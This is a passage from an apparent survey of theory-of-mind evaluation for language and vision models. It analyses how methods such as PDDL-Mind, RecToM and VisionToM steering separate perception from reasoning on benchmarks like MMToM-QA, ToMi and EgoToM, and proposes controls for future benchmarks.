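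1. **Rules.** The researchers write a fixed set of rules. These define a few kinds of fact, such as where a person is, what is in a container and what a person has seen. They also define actions such as moving, opening and grabbing, with the conditions that each action requires and the effects it has.
2. **Starting state.** A language model translates the description of the scene into facts of these kinds.
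3. **Events.** The language model translates the story into a list of actions.
4. **Trace.** An ordinary program goes through the list. If an action's conditions hold, the program applies its effects. If they don't, it skips the action.
5. **Answer.** The language model receives the trace and the question, and reasons step by step to an answer.

In one story from MMToM-QA, Karen opens and closes the fridge and then the microwave. When she opens the microwave, the program adds a salmon, a condiment bottle and a bag of chips to the list of things she has seen.

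The table shows GPT-4o's scores with the full system, with parts of it missing, and without it.

| What GPT-4o worked from | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story, reasoning step by step | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| PDDL-Mind, with rules that GPT-4o wrote itself | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| PDDL-Mind's list of events, without checked states | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| PDDL-Mind's full trace | 88.3 | 88.8 |

Most of the improvement came from translating the story into a list of events, which added 16 points on MMToM-QA and 38 on MuMA-ToM. The checked states added another 11 and 9. The MMToM-QA average in the top row weights beliefs and goals differently, so the scores in that row may come from a different sample of questions. On either weighting, the full system gains at least about 24 points on MMToM-QA.

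On MMToM-QA, the system raised scores on goal questions from 43.5 to 85.7 per cent, but on belief questions only from 85.3 to 91.0. One reason may be that the final prompt names the actions a person can take, including grabbing, so a model can infer that Mary took nothing from the cabinet.

The researchers examined 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong, 20 from each benchmark. In 13 cases, the trace was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, GPT-4o had classified a kitchen cabinet as a location, so the program did not let David open it, and the trace did not show him looking into any cabinet.

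In the other 27 cases, the reasoning was wrong even though the trace was correct. One question was whether Karen had been trying to get the chips or a remote control. GPT-4o noted that she had seen the chips and left them, which suggested she wanted something else. It still chose the chips, because nothing she had done pointed to a remote control.

The full system gets about 12 per cent of questions wrong, so the researchers estimate that failures of reasoning account for about 8 per cent. They conclude that models lose marks on these benchmarks mainly because they parse and track states poorly. However, the 40 cases are errors that remained after the repair, so they don't show how GPT-4o's original errors divided between perception and reasoning.

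### Why the two repairs had such different effects

On MuMA-ToM, GPT-4o gained 2.6 points when given the true actions and 47 with PDDL-Mind, which provides a state trace. Part of the explanation is that a state trace can include facts that a list of actions leaves out. If a list shows that Kevin opened and closed the bedroom cabinet, the model still has to work out whether there was a magazine inside, while a trace can record that directly.

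PDDL-Mind's trace also includes what a person has seen. Its rules count a person as having seen the objects in any room they enter and the contents of any container they open. The printed template for the final prompt has places for the person's actions and for what they have seen and heard, but none for the contents of the apartment. GPT-4o therefore no longer receives the information about unopened containers that Jin and colleagues thought GPT-4V had confused with people's beliefs.

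So we can't credit all of the gain to tracking the state of the world. Researchers could separate the two by giving GPT-4o a checked trace of where everything is, without the lists of what each person has seen and heard. Neither reduced version in the table does this.

But the trace can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o scored 79.6 per cent with PDDL-Mind's events and no checked states, 26 points more than it scored with the true actions in Shi and colleagues' test. The prompts may have differed in some important way, or PDDL-Mind's version may have included the starting state, which would show that the cabinet was empty.

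It is also unclear what PDDL-Mind received in place of the video. The system starts from prose, and the researchers describe no step that processes frames. MMToM-QA comes with a written account of the scene and actions, but in MuMA-ToM part of each event appears only in the video, and the researchers do not explain how they put that part into words. If they used the simulator's records, GPT-4o did not have to recognise anything in the video.

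PDDL-Mind's scores are therefore best compared with text-only ones. PDDL-Mind cites a human score of 82.5 per cent on MMToM-QA, which matches what people scored with text alone. People who also had the video scored 93.0 per cent. The text-only participants read ordinary prose, with no list of what Karen had seen.

### From what a character saw to what they believe

Jung and colleagues measured perception and reasoning separately in text. They labelled who perceived each sentence in stories from ToMi and each remark in FANToM, a set of conversations that characters join and leave. They then gave eight language models two tasks. In *perception inference*, a model had to list who perceived each sentence or remark. In *perception-to-belief inference*, it received the correct list and had to answer a question about a character's belief.

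On average, the models correctly identified the perceivers for 78.1 per cent of the sentences in ToMi and 92.6 per cent of the remarks in FANToM, which Jung and colleagues consider good performance. But a belief question can depend on several sentences. If it depended on three, and a model's errors were independent, a model with 78.1 per cent accuracy on each would get all three right only 48 per cent of the time.

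They also tried removing everything that the character in the question hadn't perceived. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ToMi.

| Model | True belief: story only | True belief: perceivers listed | True belief: story filtered | False belief: story only | False belief: perceivers listed | False belief: story filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.9 | 98.0 | 88.5 | 78.0 | 72.3 | 99.3 |
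| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 85.4 | 66.0 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 99.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.4 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 27.7 | 38.4 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.4 | 81.0 | 67.7 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 98.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 74.3 | 89.4 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 97.0 |

The story-only scores come from a separate experiment, so small differences may not mean much. But listing the perceivers raised every model's true-belief score and did little or nothing to raise most false-belief scores. Llama 3's false-belief score fell from 80.3 to 32.0 per cent. It may have started naming the object's real location more often, which is correct only in true-belief stories.

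Filtering the story raised all five false-belief scores to at least 97 per cent. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models find it hard to ignore information that the character lacks. But filtering also does much of the reasoning for the model. If the Sally-Anne story no longer mentions that Anne moved the marble, a model can answer correctly just by saying where the marble is. A test of whether a model can reason from perception to belief has to keep the move in the story and state that Sally didn't see it. PDDL-Mind's final prompt is closer to a filtered story than to a story of this kind.

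Filtering removes little from a true-belief story, because the character perceived nearly everything. GPT-4o still got only 66.0 per cent of those questions right, and events that the character missed can't explain its errors. The wording of the questions may explain some of them. Jung and colleagues note that an earlier method did better on true beliefs, and suspect it did so because it turned questions such as "Where will Bob look for the celery?" into "Where is the celery?"

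Models from 2026 can still make mistakes when inferring beliefs from perceptions if one belief is nested inside another. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 400 questions from HiToM. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model got 77.8 per cent right overall, with 88.8 per cent on questions about one character's belief and 60.0 per cent on questions about a belief about a belief.

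The RecToM method builds each character's view of the story in turn. To answer where Alice thinks Bob will search, it starts with the full sequence of events and states and removes what Alice couldn't observe. It fills the gaps by assuming that she keeps her earlier beliefs until she observes something that changes them. It then builds Bob's view in the same way, starting from Alice's view instead of the full story. GPT-5.4 answered all 400 questions correctly with this method.

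Its score fell to 93.0 per cent when each view contained only the events that the character had observed, without the resulting states. It stayed at 100 per cent when GPT-5.4, rather than a program, updated the states. So in stories this simple, a current model can update the states that PDDL-Mind leaves to a program, as long as the prompts tell it to.

RecToM relies on the benchmark's own rules about who can observe what. In HiToM, a character generally observes what happens in the room they are in. FANToM is less clear-cut, and the models sometimes treated a character who had heard only the end of a conversation as having heard all of it. Lei and colleagues say that establishing what people observed in multimodal scenes may require further work.

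### Steering vision and reasoning separately

Liu and colleagues tried to improve vision and reasoning separately inside two small models as they answered EgoToM questions from video alone. Their method, VisionToM, shifts the activations of selected attention heads, as in the steering experiments on GridToM. It has two parts:

- **Visual steering.** The researchers made small changes to the pixels of each video, chosen to make the model answer wrongly. They then shifted the model's activations away from those for the altered videos and towards those for the originals.
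- **Reasoning steering.** They kept the video the same and compared the activations for correct and incorrect answers. Small neural networks learned how to shift the activations from the incorrect pattern towards the correct one.

They used 30 per cent of the questions to work out the shifts and the other 70 per cent to test them.

| Steering | LLaVA-NeXT-Video: goal | LLaVA-NeXT-Video: belief | Qwen2.5-VL: goal | Qwen2.5-VL: belief |
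|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 38.9 | 86.9 | 35.6 |
| In a random direction | 62.1 | 39.2 | 87.1 | 36.0 |
| Visual only | 73.2 | 39.2 | 88.9 | 35.6 |
| Reasoning only | 72.6 | 45.3 | 88.4 | 40.6 |
| Both | 74.5 | 45.3 | 88.9 | 42.0 |

On beliefs, visual steering did no better than steering in a random direction, while reasoning steering added 5.0 to 6.4 points. This doesn't establish that poor reasoning, rather than poor vision, holds these models back on beliefs, because visual steering doesn't give a model correct perception. It may have left $p$ almost unchanged, and if so, it could hardly have improved the answers.

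The two kinds of steering may also be less distinct than their names suggest. On goal questions, each raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's score by 11 or 12 points on its own, but using both raised it by only 13, so they probably corrected many of the same errors.

The reasoning shifts also come from EgoToM's own answer options, so, like Hou and colleagues' training, they may partly help a model recognise how a correct option is worded. Full steering still helped when Liu and colleagues removed the options and had the models write their own answers, which is some evidence against this explanation. The share of belief answers that two AI judges rated both true and informative rose from 19.2 to 30.8 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 23.7 to 27.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL.

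### Right answers without the video

A model can also get the right answer without perceiving the relevant events. In the first example above, where $p = 0.4$, 30 of the model's 68 percentage points come from questions where it misread what the person saw. GPT-4V's 94 per cent on short-term true beliefs in MMToM-QA probably came largely from naming the container's contents as described in the text. The usual check is to remove the video and see how much of the score remains.

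About 6,400 EgoToM clips had passed the other automatic checks when Li and colleagues removed the questions that language models could answer without the video. Only about 1,200 belief questions were left. If each clip had one belief question, at least one of the two models they used could still reliably answer about four-fifths of them without the video.

Screening of this kind can push $g$ below the rate expected from random guessing. It removes questions whose most plausible answer is correct, so the most plausible answer is more often wrong in the questions that remain. A model that can't follow the video and picks the most plausible answer may then do worse than one that picks at random. This might explain why GPT-4o got only 20.4 per cent of the belief questions right in Liu and colleagues' test, where random guessing would give 25 per cent, although the difference is small enough to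 be due to chance.

For MoMentS, Villa-Cueva and colleagues also let annotators mark questions that depended on particular cues. Adding video to the transcript raised the models' scores by an average of 6.5 points on questions that depended on facial expressions or gaze, barely more than the average gain of about 6 points over all questions. Video helped a little more on questions about body language (7.9 points) and less on questions about speech (3.6 points).

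A score without video isn't an estimate of $g$, because a model that misreads a clip can answer differently from one that never saw it. A model with no clip of Nadia's kitchen might choose the drawer half the time, while a model that misread the clip could choose the bowl every time.

The difference between a model's full score and its score without video also doesn't show how many answers depended on the video. When LLaVA-Video-7B gained 12 points on MoMentS from the transcript and video, it may have kept its earlier correct answers and added new ones, or it may have lost many and gained even more. Comparing its answers question by question would show which happened.

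### Controls that separate perception from reasoning

Researchers could measure $p$ by also asking the model, for every belief question, what the person saw or heard. The model's accuracy on the belief questions would then give $r$ for the scenes it read correctly and $g$ for the scenes it misread.

FANToM does something close to this in text. Its questions cover both who has access to a piece of information and what a character believes about it. Like paired scoring, its strictest score gives credit only if a model answers every question in a set correctly. In Jung and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o got every question right in 7.7 per cent of the true-belief sets and 1.7 per cent of the false-belief sets.

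Among the video benchmarks, SpatialToM tests both what characters can see and what they know. GridToM asks which room each triangle entered, but not whether the door was open. MoMentS has questions about what characters perceive, but doesn't match them to its belief questions. MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and EgoToM have no separate perception questions. Perception questions would be safer to ask in a separate run, since they can change a model's other answers, as they did in the test with the director and the numbered blocks.

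Another control is to tell the model what the person perceived, which measures $r$ directly. GridToM does this in its text, as do Jung and colleagues when they list the perceivers. MMToM-QA could do the same from its simulator's records. The outlines and poses given to BIP-ALM don't state what the person saw. For real footage, researchers could supply only an annotator's judgement of what the person saw.

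Testing people on the same input as the models would show how much anyone can infer from it. MMToM-QA and GridToM tested people in the multimodal, text-only and video-only conditions. For example, people scored low on questions like Mary's when they had only the text, which suggests a problem with the text. But people in these tests watched continuous video, while many of the models received only a few frames. EgoToM has the same mismatch, since its participants watched clips at one and a half times normal speed and most of the models received 8 to 24 frames. If people who saw only GPT-4V's eight frames also scored close to chance, we could conclude little about the model's reasoning from its low video-only score.

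Finally, a benchmark can offer "cannot tell" as an option and make it the correct answer when the footage doesn't establish what the person saw. SpatialToM does this for some questions, while MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and EgoToM require a substantive answer. A model that missed the crucial moment could then choose "cannot tell", and researchers could distinguish it from one that confidently misread the scene. The test would also need many questions with definite answers, to catch models that overuse the option.
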